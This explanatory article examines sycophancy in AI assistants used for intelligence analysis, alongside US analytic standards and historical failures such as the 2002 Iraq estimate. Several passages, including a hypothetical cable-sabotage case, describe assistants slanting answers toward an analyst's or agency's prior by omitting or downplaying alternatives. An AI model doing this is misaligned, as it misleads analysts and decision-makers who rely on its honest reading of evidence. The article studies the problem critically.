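# AI sycophancy toward agency assumptions in intelligence and threat analysis

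## Intelligence analysis, AI assistants and sycophancy

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible dangers, and their analysts judge what it means. Some agencies are now adding AI assistants to the software those analysts use. The assistants run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models have a known weakness called sycophancy, which is a tendency to fit answers to what a user or deployer believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy.

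An AI assistant's answers might drift toward the analyst's opinion, or toward the settled views of the agency that sets it up about who is dangerous and why. If they drift toward the agency's views, a threat assessment may end up confirming what the agency believed before anyone looked at the new evidence. Most research on sycophancy concerns ordinary chatbots and their users, so applying it to intelligence work is an inference.

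### From collected reports to the policymaker

Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they delegate gathering the information, and much of its interpretation, to an intelligence service that can. The service often reports back in a short written assessment.

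In a hypothetical case, three survey ships from a rival state start to loiter over the undersea cables that carry a country's internet traffic. Satellites photograph them. A listening post picks up a radio call about a broken winch, and a human source passes on a rumour that the rival's navy has plans for the cables. Collectors write up each of these as a separate report, and the reports reach an analyst's queue among hundreds on other subjects.

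The analyst sorts them, weighs how far to trust each source and asks what would explain them all. The crews may be mapping the cables to cut them later, or they may be doing ordinary seabed science. The analyst then writes a draft that opens with its key judgements, the few sentences a busy reader will remember. A reviewer checks the draft for weak sourcing and gaps in the argument. Analysts from other offices and agencies then comment on it, a step called coordination. A naval specialist might object that a ship with a broken winch can't lower anything to the seabed, whatever its orders. If a serious disagreement remains, the paper should report it. The finished assessment goes to an official who has to decide whether to send patrol boats.

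By the time an official reads an intelligence assessment, most of the work behind it is no longer visible. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that analysts compressed their work into a finished product because its scale made recording every step impossible. It expresses hope that AI tools will let them keep a searchable, auditable log instead. Until then, officials do not see how the material was sorted, so a slant introduced early is hard to spot in the conclusion.

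### The analytic standards in ICD 203

US agencies write and review such papers under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a set of rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Parts of it bear directly on inherited assumptions. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, consider contrary information and be "alert to influence by existing analytic positions or judgments". Earlier judgements should not unduly constrain them when new developments call for a change. A separate standard forbids shaping an assessment to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy. It is aimed at politicisation, in which pressure or anticipation bends intelligence judgements toward what leaders want to hear.

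The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood to use a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80 and "very likely" 80 to 95. Likelihood is separate from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. In the cable case, the analyst might write that the ships are likely preparing for sabotage, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because the only report on intentions is a second-hand rumour.

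The paper must also keep information apart from assumptions. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument. If the argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. One such assumption would be that the survey ships take orders from the navy. Analysts should also identify and assess other plausible hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is large or an improbable event would do great damage, both of which are true of cable sabotage. They should name indicators that would make each hypothesis more or less likely.

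Each paper must also explain how its major judgements agree with, or depart from, what the agency published before. Readers can then see when the agency has changed its view, which is surely good. But every analyst also drafts with the earlier view in mind and has to explain any departure from it. Each agency checks a selection of its papers against the standards, and an ombuds at ODNI hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicisation.

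ICD 203 does not seem to have changed in 2025 or 2026. Its last known revision dates from June 2023. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list archived in 2026, still includes it, with a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* records amendments to other directives in early 2025 but none to ICD 203. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the earlier amendments to ICD 203.

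Legislators may act first, through a bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4615, that would write the standards into statute, largely in the directive's words. It would also require agencies to add a section on tradecraft, meaning the methods behind the judgements, to most assessments, with exceptions for papers under 300 words and for the President's Daily Brief. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended in August that the bill pass. By early December, there was no public sign that it had been enacted.

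### What assistants do in agencies now

The fullest public account comes from the CIA. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. In the coming years, it plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts against tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

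"It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said of the coworker. That will be hard to ensure if the coworker also drafts key judgements, because writing the first version of a judgement more or less means proposing an answer. If the model that helped write a draft is also used to check it against ICD 203, any slant in its writing might carry over to the checking. The CIA has not said publicly whether it intends to separate the two jobs.

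Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further than Ellis's quoted words, describing the report as written with no human involvement, and gave a two-year timetable for putting coworkers into every analytic platform. Neither outlet reported what the document was about or whether anyone reviewed it before it went out. The milestone is real, but the coverage gives little indication of how much judgement the software exercised. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive."

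At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, the pressure comes from the volume of data. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency wants AI to triage far more data than it can now and to pick out anomalies. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". An assistant in this role doesn't write judgements, but it affects which reports an analyst sees. A slant in that selection could be harder to catch than one in a draft, because a reviewer can't question how a report was interpreted if it never reached the queue.

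Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in August that a person will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models put out, ExecutiveGov reported. The rest of his sentence was about complying with the law, which is a different test from whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports that Kosiba also described the aim as enhancing analysts rather than replacing them.

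Much less public information is available about other countries' services. Semafor mentions that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, but gives no detail.

ODNI's rules for AI are in a second directive, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, which dates from January 2025. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject what a system produces. Agencies should tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operations or security prevent it. Where relevant, agencies must also design and deploy AI so that staff can meet the ICD 203 standards. The directive's only line on analytic bias refers the reader to ICD 203 and its implementing guidance. ICD 203 places its duties on analysts, managers and agency heads, and does not address models whose answers lean toward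 the agency's existing position.

Several people have noticed the gap. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon (2024) called for updating ICD 203 to clarify who owns AI-assisted analysis. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece from May 2026, argues that analysts should have to document the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts they used and why they chose a particular model. The Senate bill is narrower. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, it would order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. A label shows readers that a model was involved, but it doesn't help them judge which way the model's output was biased.

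### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing with plausible words. Developers then train it further on human feedback. People compare alternative answers, and the training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model partly learns to agree with them.

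An agency that deploys such a model can shape its answers without changing the model itself. It can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user writes to it. It can also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a store, such as the agency's archive of past assessments, and gives them to the model as material for its answer. When the analyst in the cable case types a one-line question about the ships, the model may also receive several pages of text that the agency supplied or selected. ICD 505 also lets agencies train or fine-tune their own models, and so influence the model itself. The contents of the CIA's and the NSA's system prompts are not public.

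### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers have no shared definition of AI sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers published since 2023 and found the word applied to behaviour as different as endorsing a false claim and overpraising somebody's essay. They classify this behaviour by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or more subtly. The table shows how many papers cover each kind; a paper can count more than once.

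| What the answer favours | Openly | Subtly |
|---|---|---|
| The user's factual claims | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| The user's opinions and interpretations | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Frames, hedges or leaves out alternatives in the user's favour (16) |
| The user's abilities and character | Praises or flatters (12) | Defers or lowers standards (1) |
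| The user's feelings | Endorses them whether or not that is warranted (11) | Comforts, or avoids unwelcome feedback (5) |

How researchers define sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures behaviors such as validating users and accepting their framing when they ask for advice. A vendor's claim to have reduced sycophancy therefore means little unless readers know which kind it refers to.

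Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers in the field. Of these, 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, and 89 per cent agreed that training on human preferences is its main cause. But their ratings of 24 specific behaviours differed widely. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about behaviour toward the user as a person. When an answer favoured the user's position, they rated it about equally sycophantic whether it did so openly or by selective framing.

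That last result matters for intelligence, where sycophancy in the subtle treatment of interpretations is probably the most worrying kind. An assistant could leave the seabed-science explanation out of a draft, or mention it in a tone that encourages readers to dismiss it, without writing anything false. The draft would still fail the standard on alternatives. Only 16 of the 70 papers deal with this kind of behaviour.

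Another difficulty is that nobody knows the right answer to an intelligence question when the analyst asks it, so a definition of sycophancy based on contradicting known facts doesn't help. Ye and colleagues describe an alternative from Atwell and colleagues (2025), who count an answer as sycophantic if it shifts toward the user's stated position by more than the rules of probability would justify on the same evidence. Some shift is legitimate under this definition, because an experienced analyst's opinion is itself a kind of evidence. But it is hard to work out how much is rational, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

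Hallucination and automation bias are easy to confuse with sycophancy. An assistant hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement with no basis in the material, such as citing an intercept that no one collected, whether or not the statement pleases the reader. It is sycophantic when its answer changes with someone's beliefs or wishes while the evidence stays the same. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sycophancy and automation bias can compound each other, since an analyst who already agrees with a slanted answer has little reason to check it.

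### Agreeing with the analyst and agreeing with the agency

Every cell in the taxonomy concerns the user, but the organisation that set up the assistant also has beliefs. In probability theory, a "prior" is what someone believes before seeing new evidence. An institutional prior is what an organisation already believes about a threat, as held in its doctrine, past reports and stated priorities. Suppose that the agency in the cable case wrote a paper five years ago concluding that the rival's survey fleet exists to prepare sabotage. Its later papers cite that paper, and the agency lists the fleet under sabotage in its priorities.

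The agency's prior may well be right, but it may also overstate or understate the threat. An assistant that leans toward an alarmist prior contributes to threat inflation, presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than an impartial reading of the evidence supports. If the agency had instead wrongly dismissed the fleet as harmless, the same lean would hide a real danger.

Suppose that the analyst is new to the desk and types, "I think this is ordinary research. What do the reports show?" An assistant that is sycophantic toward the analyst emphasizes the broken winch, leaves out the rumour about the navy's plans and concludes that the ships are probably doing science. An assistant that is sycophantic toward the agency follows the agency's assumption instead. Its system prompt describes the task as tracking preparations for sabotage, and retrieval has supplied ten old papers written on the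 assumption of sabotage. It treats the rumour as confirmation, mentions research in half a sentence and concludes that sabotage is likely. Because this answer disagrees with the analyst, it looks to the analyst like an independent second opinion rather than flattery.

A test that varies only the user's opinion would miss the second case. To detect it, the experimenter would have to keep the reports on the ships fixed and change the system prompt or the archive. If the analyst had shared the agency's view from the start, as analysts trained in an agency often do, nobody could tell from the conversation alone whether the answer followed the analyst, the agency or the evidence.

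## How shared assumptions have distorted threat assessments

Intelligence agencies interpreted evidence to fit their own beliefs long before they had AI assistants. The best documented case is the October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons. Official inquiries later reviewed the files behind it, after searchers in Iraq had established what weapons the country had.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

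A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative paper that the US intelligence agencies write together. In their estimate on Iraq, the agencies judged that Saddam Hussein's government had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, was making chemical weapons again and had biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991. It found no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, says of the agencies' judgements, "These assessments were all wrong."

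Analysts had sensible reasons to suspect that Iraq had hidden weapons. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a programme far larger and more advanced than they had supposed. Through the end of 2000, they wrote that Iraq wanted to rebuild the programme but that they had no firm evidence it had started. The WMD Commission accepts that the suspicion was reasonable but complains that it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts came to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some took contradictory reports as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

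British analysts had also underestimated Iraq before. The Butler Review, an inquiry led by the former cabinet secretary Robin Butler, reported in July 2004 that over-reaction to earlier mistakes had coloured British assessments. It found that worst-case estimates risked losing their caveats and becoming the prevailing wisdom. In trying not to underestimate Iraq again, both countries' services overestimated it.

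### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and they later obtained samples from a shipment on its way there. Strong, precisely made tubes can serve as the bodies of small artillery rockets or as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at great speed. CIA analysts concluded that these tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to that use and more likely meant for an 81-millimetre rocket.

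The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996, which was a good reason to think they were meant for rockets. According to the WMD Commission, analysts effectively set this aside by concentrating on whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. Everyone, including the Department of Energy, agreed that they could, and the CIA reported that agreement to policymakers. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals. The tubes could have been adapted for centrifuges whichever purpose Iraq had in mind, so agreement on this point did little to show whether Iraq wanted them for centrifuges or rockets.

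The match with the declared rockets was far more diagnostic, because it would be expected if Iraq wanted rockets but a strange coincidence if it wanted centrifuges. The CIA also had an answer to this: the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". Once analysts accepted that idea, evidence for rockets no longer counted against centrifuges. The commission described the result as a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

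The National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, wrongly judged the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies. CIA analysts took this as expert support and became more confident. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly to improve accuracy and partly, it seems, because they feared a demanding boss.

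Even then, some of the evidence didn't fully fit the rocket explanation. Shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories for the same rockets while still trying to buy the expensive ones abroad. The Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear. A careful analyst in 2002 could therefore have still considered the centrifuge hypothesis possible, but the material could not support the CIA's description of it as "compelling evidence".

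### Curveball and judgements built on judgements

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi defector in Germany who said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Virtually all the information US agencies had about these laboratories came from him, and he had made it up. The WMD Commission blames the Defense Department's collectors for failing to vet him, and CIA analysts for giving his reports too much weight because the reports agreed with what they already believed.

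Some people inside the agencies raised serious doubts about Curveball before the war, but those doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the United Nations. Both the estimate and the speech also used information from another source, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency already knew to be a fabricator. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling reports from sources who turned out to be lying.

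Repetition also made weak evidence seem stronger. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning, repeatedly covered Iraq's weapons. The commission noticed that a steady run of reports on one topic seem to confirm each other, even when they all come from the same source.

Speed encouraged the agencies to reuse old conclusions. An estimate normally takes three to six months. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) sets out a much shorter schedule for this one:

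| Date in 2002 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 September | The officer in charge has instructions to begin |
| 23 September | First draft goes to the agencies |
| 25 September | Analysts meet for a day to settle the text |
| 26 September | Second draft goes out |
| 1 October | Agency heads approve the estimate and it goes to print |

To meet the deadline, the drafters started with language from existing papers, and the finished estimate built on twelve of them. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body that manages these estimates, told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have formed "an amen chorus", since nobody held a different view. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency, an outside body, had sided with the Department of Energy on the tubes.

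One consequence was what the Senate Intelligence Committee called "layering", in which analysts based a new judgement on an earlier one without carrying forward the earlier one's uncertainty. In the chemical weapons judgement, for example, analysts took a certain type of tanker truck seen at suspect sites as a sign of chemical weapons activity. From the trucks they inferred that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and from the movements that it had resumed production. If each of three such steps had a 70 per cent chance of being right given the one before, the whole chain would have about a 34 per cent chance. A reader who sees only the last step cannot know this. The trucks also seemed to become more common in 2002, but that may have been entirely because satellites were photographing the sites more often.

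Managers were not well placed to catch shared assumptions. The committee found that they often approved papers without reading the raw reports behind them, and that they edited senior analysts' drafts without really testing the arguments. In February 2004 the CIA's head of analysis told staff that "the danger of inherited assumptions" might be the most important part of their tradecraft to examine.

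### What became of the dissents

The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons included dissents, as the rules required. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the main judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and saw at most a limited effort to do so. The Department of Energy disagreed that the aluminium tubes Iraq sought were for centrifuges. But according to the WMD Commission, the department still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, citing Iraq's purchases of magnets and balancing machines, its regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. Documents behind the uranium reports later proved to be forgeries.

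The government's nuclear experts had rejected the main piece of evidence, the tubes, but kept the conclusion. That makes sense if the conclusion depended more on Iraq's reputation than on that evidence.

Wording further weakened the dissent. A CIA paper written before the estimate mentioned that "some" in the intelligence community favoured conventional uses for the tubes. The same passage called the Army centre, which agreed with the CIA, the "national experts on conventional military systems". A reader would not have guessed that "some" included the Department of Energy. The imbalance was even greater outside government. Curlee (2026) recalls in *What They Want to Hear* that the claims about Curveball's laboratories and the tubes reached the public while the dissents stayed classified.

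The Senate committee's best-known explanation for this was groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group stop questioning what they all believe. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* summarised the committee as finding that analysts were incapable of considering that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes. That is slightly too strong for the intelligence community as a whole, since the State Department's analysts did doubt the nuclear case. They were able to record their doubts in writing but couldn't persuade the majority.

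### Threat inflation

Political scientists who study exaggerated dangers often discuss Iraq. In *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer define threat inflation as deliberate efforts by elites to raise more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. This definition leaves out analysts who sincerely overrate a danger, but there are good reasons to include them, since sincere exaggeration can mislead an official just as badly.

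Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) argues that open debate did not weed out bad claims about Iraq because the White House controlled the secret intelligence, presidents have special authority in foreign affairs, and the press and the opposition pushed back weakly. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also left people readier to believe the worst. Senator Jay Rockefeller later made a similar charge in the FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, accusing the administration of presenting unsubstantiated or even non-existent intelligence as fact. On this account, officials added their own exaggeration to any already in the analysts' work.

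In *Overblown* (2006), John Mueller puts more weight on incentives, arguing that politicians, security agencies, contractors and journalists all gain from alarm and face few consequences when the danger fails to appear. He writes that international terrorism had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning had. Others offer a psychological explanation, that vivid dangers seem more likely because they are easier to imagine.

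Such charges are easy to make afterwards. Nobody can observe the "disinterested analysis" used as the benchmark, and a disaster that did not happen doesn't prove that the warning was foolish. If a threat has a one in ten chance of being real and would kill thousands, an official may be right to act on it and will still look alarmist nine times out of ten. Mueller's comparison with lightning has this problem too, because it relies on past deaths, which are a poor guide to rare catastrophes and exclude any deaths that security measures prevented.

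Kaufmann anticipates the problem of hindsight and proposes signs that an observer could look for at the time, including claims beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, worst-case readings of many unrelated questions, a double standard for evidence, and circular reasoning. The CIA's handling of the tubes shows at least the last two. The Senate Intelligence Committee also tried to control for hindsight. Its staff set aside post-war discoveries, as far as they could, until they had judged the pre-war material. They still found that most of the major key judgements either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The staff probably could not forget the outcome of the war, but the State and Energy departments wrote their dissents before it began.

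### When the assumption was that no attack would come

Israel has suffered twice from the opposite mistake. Before October 1973, its military intelligence relied on what Israelis still call "the Conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Good sources had earlier supported this belief, but in the autumn of 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to go to war without waiting for those weapons, with the more limited aim of seizing ground just across the Suez Canal.

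In the first days of October 1973, Egyptian forces massed along the Suez Canal, supposedly for an exercise. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an Israeli intelligence officer, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was cover for a real attack. His superior did not send them to headquarters. On 5 October, Israeli military intelligence listed many signs of preparation for war in a paper but judged the probability of war to be low, because it saw no change in how Egypt viewed the balance of forces. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

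An earlier success had made the mistake easier to make. That spring, other Israeli leaders had feared an attack and ordered costly preparations, while military intelligence had correctly predicted that none would come. This made military intelligence more confident, and in October it interpreted similar movements in a similar way. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, later faulted it for persisting in the Conception.

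Fifty years later, Israeli leaders and intelligence officers largely assumed that Israel had deterred Hamas, which governed Gaza, and that Hamas preferred economic relief to a major war. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan, about 40 pages long, more than a year before the October 2023 attack. The plan described rocket fire, drones against the cameras and automated guns on the border, and gunmen crossing in large numbers. Officials judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023, an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

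On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in early 2025, found that mistaken assumptions about Hamas had gone largely unchallenged for years. This happened even though military intelligence had kept a devil's advocate unit since the 1970s to argue against the prevailing view.

Analysts assessing Iraq treated missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment, while Israeli officers dismissed visible preparations for an attack as exercises or fantasies. Both groups interpreted evidence in much the same way, by fitting it to what they already believed, which exaggerated the danger in one case and hid it in the other. Israel's experience is strong evidence that sceptical assessments can also be biased, so a country that corrects only for alarmism may be less prepared for the next surprise attack.

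### Honest bias, unavoidable error and politicisation

Honest analysts could have made all of these mistakes. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, describes an experiment in which people tried to identify pictures that gradually came into focus. Those who started with a very blurred version needed a clearer picture to recognise it than those who started with a sharper one, because their early guesses interfered. Similarly, analysts who have followed a subject since the first vague reports may be slower than a newcomer to notice a change.

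In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis argues that analysts thought specific evidence had persuaded them that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, when much of their confidence came from how plausible the overall story was. Saddam had possessed such weapons in the past, had used chemical ones and had obstructed inspectors. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the estimate more tentative but probably would not have reversed it. The WMD Commission came close to agreeing. It thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew.

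In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argues that some intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous and nobody can interpret it without assumptions. Remedies also have drawbacks. If analysts sound the alarm at weaker signs, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and officials will start to ignore them. His argument is a good reason not to judge a method by a single failure, but it doesn't excuse every failure. Ambiguity may explain why analysts misjudged Iraq's aluminum tubes, but it can't explain why nobody told Powell about the doubts about Curveball.

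Politicisation is different because the distortion comes from what leaders want. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner traces it to overselling, in which leaders stake their credibility on a threat and then need intelligence that matches. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, builds on Rovner to describe four forms of politicisation.

- **Direct manipulation** is a demand for a different conclusion, or the appointment of people who will supply it. In Baghdad in 2005, Curlee watched a general sit down at the laptop and delete a graph of rising attacks before a call with the president.
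- **Indirect politicisation** works through hints, such as repeated questions on one theme or access for favoured analysts. Curlee's example is the pressure for harsher estimates of Soviet forces in the 1970s, the decade of the Team B exercise.
- **Cherry-picking** leaves the analysis alone and promotes whichever reports suit the policy.
- **Retaliation** punishes analysts for unwelcome conclusions and so warns everyone else.

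Rovner's list also includes "embedded assumptions", beliefs so widely shared that they limit which questions anyone asks. These assumptions make bias harder to distinguish from political influence, since an analyst can absorb a government's view of an enemy without feeling any pressure.

Which of these applied to Iraq is still in dispute. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the pre-war assessments, and analysts universally told it that pressure had not changed their judgements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the October 2002 estimate departed sharply from earlier ones, which suggests but does not prove undue influence. The analysts' denials have some value, but they are weak evidence against indirect pressure because, as Curlee observes, people who bend to a hint can tell themselves that the argument persuaded them. An email from the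 eve of Powell's speech supports the suspicion. In it, a CIA official responded to a colleague's doubts about Curveball by saying that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

### Political pressure at the CIA since 2025

Worries about politicisation have grown sharply since President Trump's second term began in January 2025. The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity surveys staff every year, and in July 2026 The Atlantic reported a significant rise in the number who feared that political influence was undermining objective analysis. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes The Atlantic's account of some employees feeling pressure to reach preferred outcomes. Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) adds that respondents were particularly dispirited by the decision of Tulsi Gabbard, then director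 of national intelligence, to revoke the security clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials.

The survey is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. The CIA has not published it, participation was voluntary, and The Atlantic, which relied on anonymous people who knew the results, could not establish how many employees had answered. It measures concern, which can rise even if no assessment has changed. Representative Jim Himes offered some support in November, when he told Reuters that a separate, legally required survey of the intelligence agencies showed staff beginning to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. Himes, a Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January, also sees evidence that analysts hesitate to write on controversial subjects, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy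 agencies* (2026). The second survey is also unpublished, and Himes is a political opponent of the administration.

The firings are better documented. Early in 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The council concluded that it was not, which undercut the administration's legal case for deporting alleged members. Curlee, who relayed the request as a White House official, writes that Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. Gabbard fired the chair and another senior analyst in May. The administration says it is ending the political misuse of intelligence.

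Anxiety about pleasing officials is older than this administration. The Intercept (2024) reported on a RAND study in which a former intelligence official described a "culture of fear" in dealings with the White House. The study found that people tried to avoid conflict and please their political superiors.

Less cooperation between agencies may add to the problem. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, though one official said it had resumed on some papers. Joint papers force agencies to put their disagreements side by side, even if they cannot be relied on to correct a shared belief, as 2002 showed. The State Department's dissent on Iraq exists because of that process.

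### The 19 withdrawn or revised reports

On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 reports from the past decade, saying there was "absolutely no room for bias" in the agency's work. According to CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of presidential appointees, had reviewed hundreds of reports and judged that these 19 failed the standards of analytic tradecraft and political independence. An internal review under Ellis, the deputy director, reached the same conclusion.

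The CIA released redacted versions of three of the retracted reports, which covered women's role in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Lyngaas (2026) notes in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that one came out under each of the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations, so the agency was not singling out one president's term. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision, saying that reports of this kind "contain no intelligence".

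Former officials told The New York Times that the reports simply reflected past administrations' policy priorities, according to Fox News. That defence lends Ratcliffe a little support, because if an administration's interests decide what analysts study, its assumptions can enter the work before anyone starts writing. But Brian O'Neill, a retired senior CIA officer who once reviewed the President's Daily Brief, argues in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that a choice of topic does not show bias, because analysts are supposed to follow the questions policymakers ask. He read the three reports and found clear judgements, cited evidence and no policy advice.

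Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, tests the report on extremism against later events. The report had described women taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber, who had done such work for the Terrorgram Collective, a violent white supremacist network, to 30 years in prison. One case cannot prove that a general judgement was sound, but it makes the subject hard to dismiss as a political fad. Stabile also notes that the board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who became known for disputing intelligence on Russian interference in the 2016 election. In a statement titled *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office objects that intelligence professionals should make such judgements themselves.

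Ratcliffe had a stronger case in an earlier dispute over the 2016 election, which involved specific faults that outsiders can discuss. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) warned that press leaks had risked anchoring analysts to a conclusion before they began work. WKMS's *CIA reviews report on Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2025) reported that the review also criticised the rushed schedule and the inclusion of the Steele dossier, an opposition research file. However, O'Neill notes that the review did not repudiate the finding of Russian interference, although Ratcliffe presented the review as proof that officials had manipulated intelligence.

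The CIA gives no such detail in its announcement about the 19 reports. It names no faulty source or unsupported inference in the three it released, and the critics have the stronger case on those three. The other 16 remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge them. Curlee wants Congress to require a written reason for every withdrawal, to be sent to the intelligence committees along with any dissents. Without a stated reason, analysts have to guess what was wrong with the work, and O'Neill expects them to hedge and avoid conclusions that might bring trouble. Withdrawals may also change what AI assistants find when they search an agency's archive, so the leadership's view of acceptable analysis could shape the assistants' answers too.

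## The view that AI assistants will reinforce an agency's assumptions

The most pessimistic view of AI assistants in intelligence is that they will strengthen whatever the agency already believes, even if nobody intends it. Most of the people behind the 2002 estimate on Iraq were trying to get it right, but they interpreted new evidence in light of old conclusions. An assistant that works from the same conclusions, and was rewarded in training for pleasing people, might do the same thing faster and more fluently.

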